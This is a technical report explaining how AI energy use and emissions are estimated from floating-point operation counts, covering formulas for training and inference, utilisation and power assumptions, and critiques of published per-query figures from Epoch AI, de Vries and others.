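# Estimating AI energy use and emissions from operation counts, and the assumptions involved

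## What a FLOPs-based estimate is and which quantities it needs

A FLOPs-based estimate uses the amount of arithmetic an AI system does to work out its electricity use and the resulting greenhouse gas emissions. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Running a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists almost entirely of these operations. Anyone who knows the model's design can calculate the number of operations without running the model, then convert it into energy and emissions using figures for the chips, the data center and the power grid.

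Measuring a model's energy use directly requires telemetry from the chips or power instruments on the servers, as *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) points out, and for a commercial chatbot only the operator has access to either. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used readings from the power supplies of the machines that serve Google's Gemini app and reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt. The same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query without explaining how the company got the number or what it covered. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) calls this lack of model-specific data from providers a core obstacle to better assessments. Outsiders who want a figure for a particular commercial model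 usually have to calculate one, as do developers who want a figure before the model exists.

### The units

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) gives an average of 0.75 words per OpenAI token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and then uses to process tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network, so their operation count depends on the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

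Training a recent frontier model takes about 10^26 FLOPs, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many operations at once. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that many published estimates assume, has a rated peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This report writes that rate as FLOP/s and the number of operations as FLOPs. Papers often use "FLOPS" for both, so readers have to tell from the context which one is meant.

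Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so an H100 running at its rated power of 700 watts uses 700 joules every second. A watt-hour is one watt sustained for an hour, or 3,600 joules. An average American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day.

### The calculation as one chain

With those units the whole estimate fits on a line:

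emissions = (FLOPs ÷ achieved FLOP/s) × power × PUE × carbon intensity

Dividing the number of operations by the speed a chip actually achieves gives the time in chip-seconds. The number of chips isn't needed, because ten chips running for one second and one chip running for ten seconds both give ten chip-seconds. The achieved speed is always lower than the rated peak, often much lower, and the ratio of achieved to peak speed is the compute utilisation. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the power draw per chip gives the energy in joules, and dividing by 3.6 million converts this to kilowatt-hours.

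Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and power conversion losses. Google reports a PUE of about 1.1 for its sites, while a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of about 1.56. Carbon intensity is the mass of CO2-equivalent (all greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect) that the grid emits per kilowatt-hour. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (Eimler, Erle and colleagues, 2026) uses 384 grams for the United States.

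*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports every factor needed to estimate the emissions from training GPT-3. The run took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs. Each V100, an older Nvidia GPU, achieved 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, so the run needed about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 14.8 days on 10,000 chips. At 330 watts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, that is roughly 1,170 megawatt-hours. A PUE of 1.10 raises the total to 1,287 megawatt-hours, which produces 552 tonnes of emissions at the US average of 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

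OpenAI had measured the operations, speed, power and PUE itself, and only the carbon intensity was a stand-in. If an outsider had the same operation count but took the speed and power from the V100's specifications, 125 trillion FLOP/s and 300 watts, the same calculation would give about 230 megawatt-hours, less than a fifth of the real figure. Nearly all of the gap arises because the specified speed is much higher than the measured one.

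So the multiplication is trivial, and what matters is where each factor comes from. For a query to a commercial model the position is usually this:

| Factor | Where an outsider gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The provider's usage record, or a typical length | Measured for one's own requests, otherwise assumed |
| Active parameters | The published design of an open model; a guess for a closed one | Known or assumed |
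| FLOPs | Tokens and active parameters together | Derived |
| Peak FLOP/s and rated power | The chip maker's specifications, once one has decided which chip it is | Published; the choice of chip is assumed |
| Compute utilisation | Tests on other systems | Measured elsewhere, assumed to carry over |
| Share of rated power drawn | Tests on other systems | Measured elsewhere, assumed to carry over |
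| PUE | The operator's reports, or an industry average | Measured by operators, assumed for the site |
| Carbon intensity | Grid statistics | Measured; the location is often assumed |

The FLOP count is the only derived quantity, and for a closed model even that rests on a guess about size. Because the estimate is a product of its quantities, an error in any of them carries straight through to the result. For example, a parameter count that is double the true value doubles the estimated energy and emissions. This is the main criticism Elsworth and colleagues make of model-based estimates. They consider such estimates useful for showing the scale of the problem but highly sensitive to assumptions whose errors can compound. Vartziotis and colleagues, who build such estimates, say theirs are not meant to replace power measurements.

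### Three other ways to get a figure

Other methods also multiply time by power, or use an instrument that does so, but they obtain the two values differently from the FLOPs method.

Metering is the most direct way to find a model's energy use. CodeCarbon and Zeus are free tools that read the hardware's power draw while a model runs. According to *EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025), these tools can track models that people run themselves, but the energy of requests to a provider's servers has to be estimated. Even a metered figure usually involves some assumption. Eimler and colleagues explain that when CodeCarbon cannot read a chip's power draw, it assumes half the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the maximum heat that the cooling system has to remove, which people commonly use as the rated power. They also cite tests in which CodeCarbon's figures were about 20 per cent too low, because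 software on the machine cannot measure losses in the power supply or the cooling. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) sampled GPU power at intervals of less than a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 for the rest of the server and by a PUE of 1.2, so a little over half of its total energy comes from the multipliers.

The second method estimates emissions from training time and needs no information about the model. Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, built a web calculator for this, generally known as mlco2. The user enters the type of GPU, the training time and the cloud region, and the calculator multiplies the time by the GPU's rated power and the carbon intensity of the local grid. In their data, carbon intensity ranged from 20 grams per kilowatt-hour in Quebec to more than 800 in places that burn mostly fossil fuel, so the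 choice of region alone could change the estimate forty-fold. In an example from *Counting Carbon* (2023), one 300-watt GPU running for 100 hours on a grid at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour emits 15 kilograms. With several GPUs, the time is the total across all of them, so 16 GPUs running for a day use 384 GPU hours. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), most research on training footprints has worked in roughly this way because data on the GPUs' exact power consumption are missing.

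Patterson and colleagues ran the calculator, which uses rated power, on their own models and got between 0.53 and 1.64 times the emissions they had worked out from measured power, with a geometric mean of 0.92. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) tested it at low GPU loads, where it seemed to overestimate consumption by a wide margin. An error within a factor of two is therefore a fair expectation for a long training run on busy chips. The main limitation is that the method requires GPU hours, which developers often publish for training but no provider publishes for a single query. A FLOPs-based estimate fills this gap by computing the hours from the operation count.

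Jegham and colleagues instead measure response speed through the provider's public interface. They divide the length of the reply by the number of tokens per second that a user receives, add the wait before the first token, and multiply by a share of the server's power and by the PUE. For a short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a 300-token reply, they get 0.42 watt-hours. This method needs neither the FLOP count nor the utilisation, because the observed speed already reflects both. But a user sees only one stream, so the method has to assume how many requests share the server. Jegham and colleagues assume eight. With sixteen, at the same speed and power draw, the energy per request would halve.

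Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft study, by using the throughput of an eight-GPU server under full load. Their median for models above 200 billion parameters is 0.31 watt-hours per ordinary query. But the throughput figures come from benchmarks of open models, so for a closed model the reader still has to guess which open one it resembles.

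### From training runs to single queries

Early work focused on training. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) ran several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power draw of the GPUs and CPUs, and scaled the results up to the training times that the models' developers had reported. They then applied a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of the US grid. Their largest figure, 626,155 pounds of CO2-equivalent (284 tonnes), was for a neural architecture search, an automated search for a better model design.

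Patterson and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, where the search had taken place, put the true emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell and colleagues' estimate. Part of the difference came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre, but most of it arose because Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search used the full-size task, when it had used a small test task. They had metered real hardware with some care, but this one wrong input still threw their estimate off by more than a factor of ten. Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should measure and publish their own figures, and did so for four Google models alongside GPT-3.

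*LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) predicts a model's carbon footprint instead of recording it. It estimates FLOPs from the parameter count and energy from the FLOPs, and adds the emissions from making the hardware. Its predictions came within 8.2 per cent of the footprints that Google had published.

By then attention was shifting from training to inference. A model is trained once but queried for as long as it is in service, and Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) note in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* that inference can account for up to 90 per cent of life-cycle energy. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that one ChatGPT request used about 3 watt-hours. That figure started the argument over the energy used by single queries, and much of the later work has tried to correct or replace it. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues list eight earlier formulas for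 inference energy, most of them from 2026. Their own formula, which predicts energy from a model's architecture, had a mean error of 12 per cent across 13 models on H100 chips.

Epoch AI responded to de Vries with a FLOPs-based estimate. This section uses its central case as a running example, in which a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a reply of 500 output tokens. The parameter count is Epoch AI's deliberately high guess for GPT-4o, which assumes 400 billion parameters with a quarter of them active. Eimler and colleagues arrive at the same 100 billion for leading models in general, by analogy with Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reply length is also high, since replies in a large set of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 270 tokens. The example assumes that the model runs on H100s and that the prompt is a short typed question, so processing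 the prompt (prefill) takes little computation compared with generating the reply one token at a time (decode).

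## Counting the floating-point operations in a training run or a query

The first factor in the chain is the number of FLOPs. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) points out that researchers always estimate this number rather than measure it, with methods that differ widely from paper to paper. They can do this because nearly every large language model is a transformer, which passes each token through a stack of near-identical layers, and almost all the arithmetic in those layers is matrix multiplication.

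### Two operations per parameter

A model represents each token as a list of numbers. A layer multiplies that list by a grid of parameters, also called weights, to get a new list. For each weight, the chip multiplies the weight by one number from the old list and adds the product to a running total for the new one, which takes two floating-point operations (FLOPs). The model uses each weight once per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token for a forward pass, one trip through the model. This count is the same for prompt tokens and reply tokens.

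The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts operations the same way, with one addition and one multiplication for each active parameter. The factor of two often causes confusion because chips often perform the pair as a single step, called a multiply-accumulate, and some software counts that step as one operation. Counts from such software need to be doubled. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which many later papers cite for these formulas, describes 2N as a number of "add-multiply operations", but the 2 already counts the addition and the multiplication separately, so 2N should not be doubled.

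If a developer publishes a model's dimensions but not its size, the parameter count follows from the dimensions. Faiz and colleagues use this formula in LLMCarbon:

N ≈ 12lh² + Vh

Here l is the number of layers, h is the hidden size (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token) and V is the size of the vocabulary. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, has four grids of h × h weights, or 4h² in total. Three of them turn the token's list into a query, a key and a value, and the fourth processes the result. The feed-forward block expands the list to 4h numbers and reduces it back to h, which takes two grids of 4h² weights each. Each layer therefore has 12h² weights. The vocabulary table adds h numbers for each of the V tokens.

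GPT-3 has 96 layers, a hidden size of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 51,200 tokens. The layers hold 12 × 96 × 12,288² = 173.9 billion parameters, and the vocabulary table holds another 0.6 billion. The total of 174.6 billion is within 0.25% of the official 175 billion, and implies that a forward pass takes about 350 billion FLOPs per token.

The formula works this well only for models with GPT-3's proportions. Faiz and colleagues found an error below 2 per cent for most of the models they checked with that layout, but the formula was more than 7 per cent too low for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Both have extra weights that encode the positions of tokens, 21.5 billion of them in Gopher's case. Google's T5 needs a different formula because its feed-forward block lengthens its lists 64-fold instead of four-fold. Using the developer's published parameter count, where there is one, is safer.

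### Six operations per parameter in training

Training adds a second phase. After the forward pass, the software compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works back through the layers to find out how each weight should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the reason: each layer needs gradients (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error) for its weights and also for its inputs, so that the layer before it can continue the calculation. Each of the two takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication. The total is therefore 2N + 4N = 6N FLOPs per token, and a training run on D tokens takes

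training FLOPs ≈ 6ND

GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion is 3.14 × 10^23. The GPT-3 example in the previous section began with this figure, so even for that well-documented run, the operation count was calculated from a formula rather than measured.

The usual 6ND count omits some work that chips do. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so many training programs discard some and recompute them later. This adds up to one more forward pass and raises the count from 6N to as much as 8N operations per token. The Megatron-LM paper includes the extra pass in its count. In its tests on a 145-billion-parameter model, recomputation lowered throughput by up to 33 per cent at small batch sizes, but it also allowed larger batches, with up to twice the best throughput achieved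 without it. An estimate can use either convention, as long as the achieved FLOP/s in the next step follows the same one. Dividing 6ND by a speed that includes recomputed operations would make the run look up to a quarter shorter than it was.

Developers train a model further after this main run, and this can take more FLOPs per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the FLOPs for each stage. Fine-tuning on example answers takes 6N per token for every pass through the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes 2N per token, checking them against a frozen reference copy of the model takes another 2N, and the training step takes 6N. The total is 10N per token, or 8N without a reference copy.

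### What attention adds

The 2N rule counts only arithmetic that involves the model's weights. It therefore misses the operations in which attention multiplies pairs of vectors that the model has just computed.

Suppose the model is generating a token and there are already c tokens in the context, meaning the prompt plus the reply so far. In each layer, the new token has a query of h numbers, and every earlier token has a key and a value of h numbers each. The chip multiplies the query by each key to get a score, at 2h FLOPs per earlier token. It then adds up the values in proportion to their scores, at another 2h. Over all layers this gives

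attention FLOPs per generated token ≈ 4 · l · h · c

In a prompt of L tokens, the number of preceding tokens rises from zero for the first token to almost L for the last. The average is L/2, so the whole prompt takes 2 · l · h · L² FLOPs. Vartziotis and colleagues use both expressions. The formula in the Megatron-LM paper gives twice as much for a prompt because it counts every pair of tokens, although each token attends only to the ones before it.

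Early papers could ignore attention operations because their models had short contexts. The GPT-3 paper leaves them out on the grounds that they usually take less than 10 per cent of the compute, and the formula gives about 3 per cent for GPT-3 with its context of 2,048 tokens. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes attention in its training counts, at 12 · l · h · c per token, which is three times the forward-pass count. For a model with 18.4 billion parameters and the same context length, attention takes 6 billion FLOPs per token and the weights take 110 billion.

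Contexts can now be far longer. The table applies the formula to a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Its weights require 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion FLOPs per token at any context length.

| Tokens in context | Attention FLOPs per generated token | Attention as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 billion | 2% |
| 10,000 | 26 billion | 16% |
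| 53,400 | 140 billion | 50% |
| 128,000 | 336 billion | 71% |

Each token of context adds 4 × 80 × 8,192 = 2.6 million FLOPs to the arithmetic for each new token, so the added operations equal the parameter-based count of 140 billion at about 53,000 tokens. Above that length, a count based only on parameters omits more than half of the arithmetic for each new token. The break-even length for processing a prompt is twice as long, about 107,000 tokens, because the average token in a prompt attends to only half of it.

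These formulas probably overcount the operations for a commercial model with a very long context window. Epoch AI notes that Google has offered windows of one to two million tokens since Gemini 1.5, and considers it almost certain that this required some improvement on quadratic growth. Outsiders don't know which improvements a given provider uses.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The 2N rule also assumes that every token uses every weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all layers have many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks one or a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters.

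Google's GShard has 619 billion parameters, but Faiz and colleagues count its operations using only the 2.3 billion in its dense base model, the version with a single ordinary feed-forward block in each layer. By this method, training on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 2.3 billion × 10^12 = 1.38 × 10^22 FLOPs, close to the published figure of 1.33 × 10^22. Using all 619 billion parameters would give a count 269 times as high.

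The same method gives 8.9 × 10^22 FLOPs for Google's Switch Transformer, which has 1.5 trillion parameters and a dense base of 7.41 billion, compared with a published 8.2 × 10^22. The Switch Transformer count is 8.2 per cent too high, and the previous model's is 3.8 per cent too high. LLMCarbon's emissions estimates for the two models are too high by the same percentages, so the whole error comes from the operation count. The dense base matches the active parameters only if the router picks one expert per token. If it picks two, the second expert's weights must be included too.

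DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, needs 74 billion FLOPs per token. That is about a fifth of what GPT-3 needs, although DeepSeek-V3 has almost four times as many parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to the training of Trinity Large, an open model with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Training on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Counting all 400 billion parameters would have given about 4 × 10^25.

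A model's total size is a poor guide to its active size. The ratio of total to active parameters is about 3.6 to 1 for Mistral's Mixtral models and 18 to 1 for DeepSeek-V3. The running example assumes 4 to 1; at DeepSeek's ratio, the same model would have only 22 billion active parameters. Some estimates skip this adjustment. Vartziotis and colleagues enter OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model, at its full 120 billion parameters, and they list expert routing among the factors their FLOP model does not fully capture.

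Attention's operation count doesn't shrink in the same way, because it depends on the number of layers and the width, not on the number of weights. Attention therefore starts to need more operations than the rest of the model at a shorter context in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense model with the same total size.

### The running example and a factor-of-three error

For the running example, the 2N rule gives:

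500 tokens × 2 FLOPs × 100 billion parameters = 10^14 FLOPs

A 20-word question is about 27 tokens, which adds about 5 per cent to the operation count. Attention adds less than 1 per cent, because the context never gets longer than about 530 tokens. Both additions are small compared with the uncertainty in the parameter count, so the example keeps the round figure of 10^14 operations.

Epoch AI's count also leaves out speculative decoding, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company uses it. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. It would make the reply faster but slightly increase the number of FLOPs, because the large model still does 2N operations for every drafted token, including the ones it rejects.

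A more serious mistake is to apply the training figure to a query. The estimator that Vartziotis and colleagues published in July 2026 uses 6 FLOPs per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. They describe this as a commonly used approximation for the forward pass and cite two papers for it, including *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. But that paper gives 2 FLOPs per parameter for the forward pass and reaches 6 only by adding the backward pass. Answering a query doesn't update the model's parameters, so it needs no backward pass. Faiz and colleagues use 6 for training and 2 for inference, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also from July 2026, uses 2 wherever the model only generates or evaluates text.

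With a factor of 6, the running example comes to 3 × 10^14 FLOPs instead of 10^14, and Llama 3.3 appears to need 420 billion FLOPs per token instead of 140 billion. The simplest version of the estimator multiplies the count by a fixed energy per FLOP, so its energy figures also triple. For Llama 3.3 it gives 218 millijoules per output token, where the correct count would give 73. The error is harder to see in the full version, because calibration subtracts the computing energy from measured totals and attributes the remainder to memory traffic. An inflated count therefore leaves too little energy for memory but need not make the total wrong. The error also makes attention look less important than it is, since the context length at which attention appears to need as many FLOPs as the rest of the arithmetic rises from 53,000 tokens to 160,000.

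### How many tokens a query really uses

The formulas convert a token count into FLOPs, but they don't supply the count, which can vary by far more than a factor of three. Different token counts account for most of the gap between de Vries's older estimate of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request and Epoch AI's much lower figure. According to Epoch AI, de Vries's estimate assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which means a reply of about 1,500 words to an ordinary question.

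**Hidden reasoning.** Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Users often don't see all of these steps, but each token in them still takes the usual 2N FLOPs to generate. Epoch AI put five questions from its author's chat history to several models and used the token counts that OpenAI's programming interface reports. Replies averaged 540 tokens for GPT-4o and, among the reasoning models, 1,392 for OpenAI's o1, 1,374 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 1,794 for DeepSeek-R1. Five questions are too few for a reliable average, and the author calls the test a rough check. Still, a count based on the visible answer alone would have missed most of the arithmetic for the reasoning models. If the reply in the running example were 2.5 times as long, the count would rise to 2.5 × 10^14.

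The example model needs 10,000 × 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^15 FLOPs to process a 10,000-token document, roughly a short academic paper. That is twenty times the FLOPs needed to generate the reply, even excluding attention. Energy use rises by less because a chip can process prompt tokens together, which brings it closer to its peak speed than generating tokens one at a time. Epoch AI estimates that such a query uses about 2.5 watt-hours, roughly eight times its figure for a short question. For 100,000 tokens of input, it estimates almost 40 watt-hours. That is sixteen times the energy for ten times the input, and the quadratic attention term accounts for the more-than-proportional increase.

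**Cached input.** During prefill the model computes a key and a value for every token in every layer and stores them in the KV cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the server can load the stored results and skip prefill for that part, which saves 2N FLOPs per cached token. Each new token still needs 4 · l · h FLOPs to attend to each cached one.

Caching matters most for AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading files. Each step is a separate call to the model, and each call includes the whole history so far. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens, makes 20 calls and adds 2,000 tokens of results before each call after the first, the calls process 580,000 input tokens in total, of which only 48,000 are new. With the example model, prefill takes 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPs if the server recomputes everything and just under 10^16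 if it caches, excluding attention. Estimates from the same usage record can therefore differ by a factor of twelve, depending on whether they assume caching.

In a 2026 Climate Brink post, which also appears on Skeptical Science as *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather analysed his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which records the token counts of every model call. Over eight weeks, the 1,138 prompts he typed set off more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt. These calls processed 3.2 billion tokens, or roughly 2.9 million per prompt, whereas an ordinary chat exchange without reasoning or web search uses about a thousand. About 96 per cent of Hausfather's tokens were cache reads, and only 0.4 per cent were text that the model wrote.

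Hausfather estimates that his 1,138 prompts over eight weeks used about 170 kilowatt-hours of data-centre electricity, with a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 watt-hours per prompt (60 to 290), around 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. Multiplying the number of prompts by the published figures for chat would have given a total of only about 0.3 kilowatt-hours. The token counts are measured, but he took the energy per token from three published sets of factors because Anthropic has released no figures of its own.

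The result depends heavily on the energy used by a cache read. Hausfather assumes 10 per cent of the energy of a fresh input token, with bounds of 1 and 25 per cent. The 10 per cent is the ratio of Anthropic's prices, which is only indirect evidence about energy. The FLOP formulas offer a rough check. His averages work out at about 220,000 cached tokens and 9,000 new ones per call. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.3, attention from the new tokens to the cached ones would take about four times as many FLOPs as the new tokens need for the weights. This comes to about 17 per cent of a fresh token's 2N FLOPs for each cached token, which is within his range. Anthropic doesn't publish the design of its models, and a form of attention that needs fewer FLOPs would lower the figure.

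Hausfather's usage is unusually heavy. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) had already combined Claude Code logs with Epoch AI's estimates and Anthropic's prices, treating fresh input, cached input and output separately. Hausfather reports that Couch's median session used 592,000 tokens in 24 calls and about 41 watt-hours. Hausfather's own median session used around ten million tokens, more than a hundred calls and about 600 watt-hours, partly because he ran several agents at once on large data analyses. The results are closer per token, at about 70 watt-hours per million for Couch and 60 for Hausfather, so most of the difference between the sessions comes from the number of tokens used.

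Even a complete log is easy to misread. Claude Code writes several lines for each model response, each with the full token count, so adding up the lines inflates the total about 2.2-fold. Hausfather corrected for this, then found that the AI-written code for his analysis had counted every token twice because the log files existed in two places. He noticed only because the total looked too high.

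## Converting operations into chip energy with utilisation and power

After the operation count, an estimate needs the speed that a chip achieves and the power that it draws while working. For a commercial service, an outsider knows only the published maximum for each and has to borrow two percentages from other systems. Epoch AI's estimate of February 2025, the source of the running example, assumes that GPT-4o runs on H100s at 10 per cent of their peak speed and 70 per cent of their peak power:

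10^14 FLOPs ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 10%) = 1.01 chip-seconds

1.01 chip-seconds × 1,500 watts × 70% = 1,062 joules ≈ 0.3 watt-hours

At full speed the chip would need only a tenth of a second. A server generates many replies at once, so a user can wait much longer than a second for a reply that uses about one second of a chip's time.

The 1,500 watts is more than double the H100's rating of 700. Nvidia's DGX server, a common machine with eight H100s, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, because its other components need power too. Epoch AI adds 10 to 20 per cent for the data centre, giving 1,400 to 1,530 watts. The 0.3 watt-hours therefore already includes the data centre's overhead, and multiplying it by a PUE would count that overhead twice. The GPU itself accounts for 0.14 of the 0.3 watt-hours.

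The 70 per cent comes from a team at Microsoft Azure, who ran several language models under a steady stream of requests. The GPUs typically drew 60 to 80 per cent of their rated power, rising to 100 per cent during prefill. Epoch AI applies this GPU percentage to the whole 1,500 watts, which includes the rest of the server and the building, although their power use may not follow the GPU's load. A study of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, found an average of about 25 per cent, but its server handled 558 requests an hour, one at a time. Epoch AI considers the Azure tests closer to a large commercial service, but thinks their power figures may still be too high because real traffic has quiet periods.

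### Why de Vries's estimate was ten times higher

The older figure of 3 watt-hours came from a cost comparison, not an operation count. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, multiplied that ratio by 0.3 watt-hours, Google's 2009 figure for the electricity used by one search. The chairman was talking about money, so the calculation assumes that energy use rises in proportion to cost.

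De Vries then checked the result against a bottom-up cost model from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers with eight A100 GPUs each (the generation before the H100). Running at 6.5 kilowatts each, those servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day. Patel and Ahmad assumed 13 million daily users with 15 replies each, or 195 million replies, which gives 2.9 watt-hours per reply. De Vries treats this as an upper limit because 6.5 kilowatts is the most a server can draw.

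The cross-check rests on operation counts, so it can be compared with Epoch AI's estimate factor by factor. It implies 12.8 chip-seconds per reply (28,936 GPUs × 86,400 seconds ÷ 195 million), against one for Epoch AI. Its power figure is lower, at about 810 watts per GPU against Epoch AI's 1,050. Its higher energy estimate therefore comes entirely from chip time, and mostly from the operation count. Patel and Ahmad assumed a model with 175 billion parameters and replies of 2,000 tokens, which takes 7 × 10^14 FLOPs, seven times the count in the running example. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from the slower chip, prompt processing and GPUs that they assumed would sit idle half the time.

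If energy fell in proportion to reply length, the cross-check would have given about 0.7 watt-hours for 500-token replies. Epoch AI gives the token count, the newer chip and the smaller number of active parameters as reasons for the gap.

De Vries also cited measured data from BLOOM, which used 914 kilowatt-hours for 230,768 requests, or 3.96 watt-hours each. That figure is sound for the server measured, but the server processed requests one at a time, so its power was spread over far fewer tokens than on a commercial server. Microsoft's *Energy Use of AI Inference* finds that estimates based on non-production conditions can overstate energy by 4 to 20 times.

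### Where the 10 per cent comes from

Compute utilisation affects Epoch AI's estimate more than any other input except the FLOP count, and it has the weakest evidence of any input. Epoch AI assumes 10 per cent, a figure it calls rough. At 5 per cent the estimate would be 0.6 watt-hours, and at 20 per cent it would be 0.15. One of Epoch AI's two arguments for 10 per cent is that training often reaches 30 to 50 per cent, and inference must be lower because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. This sets an upper limit on utilisation but doesn't give a specific value.

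The second argument derives a number from prices. Many companies sell access to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta whose size is public. Because anyone can offer the same model, competition should keep prices close to costs, and Epoch AI assumes that providers make no profit at all. The steps are:

1. Each token takes 2 × 405 billion = 8.1 × 10^11 FLOPs, so a million tokens take 8.1 × 10^17.
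2. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 7.2 × 10^18 per hour.
3. Renting one costs about $2 an hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^18 operations at full speed.
4. A million tokens should therefore cost about 22 cents. Providers charged $3.50 on average.

Epoch AI concludes that providers need roughly ten times as many GPUs as they would at full speed, which means utilisation of about 10 per cent. But the figures in its argument, 22 cents and $3.50, give a ratio of about 6 per cent, which suggests lower utilisation.

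The price argument also measures utilisation against the chip's 8-bit peak, because companies that host open models usually run them with 8-bit numbers, but the energy estimate applies the resulting percentage to the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. Ten per cent utilisation is therefore 198 trillion FLOP/s in the price argument but 99 trillion in the energy estimate.

We can calculate throughput directly from the prices, without using percentages. A provider that charges $3.50 can rent an H100 for an hour and three quarters with that money, and the chip has to perform 8.1 × 10^17 FLOPs in that time. This requires 129 trillion FLOP/s, which is 6 per cent of the 8-bit peak and 13 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's rounding lowers the energy estimate and its switch between peaks raises it, so the two effects nearly cancel. At 129 trillion FLOP/s, the running example takes 0.78 chip-seconds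 and uses 0.23 watt-hours, about a quarter less energy than the published figure.

The assumption of zero profit pushes the estimate up. If GPU rental made up two thirds of the price and the rest went on staff, other costs and profit, the same prices would imply 193 trillion FLOP/s and 0.15 watt-hours. The estimate could instead be too low if OpenAI serves GPT-4o with 16-bit numbers, because its chips would have to move twice as much data for each token as the 8-bit services do. Where data movement limits speed, that would roughly halve the speed and raise the estimate to about 0.45 watt-hours. The prices also come from a dense model with four times as many active parameters as the example, and a mixture-of-experts model may not achieve the same speed.

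A provider pays rent for its GPUs at night as well as at peak hours, so a speed estimated from prices averages over busy and quiet periods. The 70 per cent figure for power, however, comes from GPUs with a constant supply of work. Combining the two treats idle chips as if they drew nearly as much power as busy ones. If the chips were idle half the time and drew a quarter of their maximum power while idle, the average power would be 48 per cent of the maximum instead of 70, and the estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 watt-hours. Epoch AI acknowledges that it ignores idling and that this makes its figure pessimistic.

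### A test with long prompts

The 10 per cent utilisation cannot hold for prefill, because Epoch AI's published figures are possible only if prefill runs more efficiently than decode. At 10 per cent and 1,050 watts, the 2 × 10^15 FLOPs that the weights require for a 10,000-token prompt would use 5.9 watt-hours, and the reply would add 0.3. Epoch AI's figure for the whole query is about 2.5 watt-hours. For a 100,000-token prompt, the weights alone would use 59 watt-hours, before counting attention, while the published figure is almost 40.

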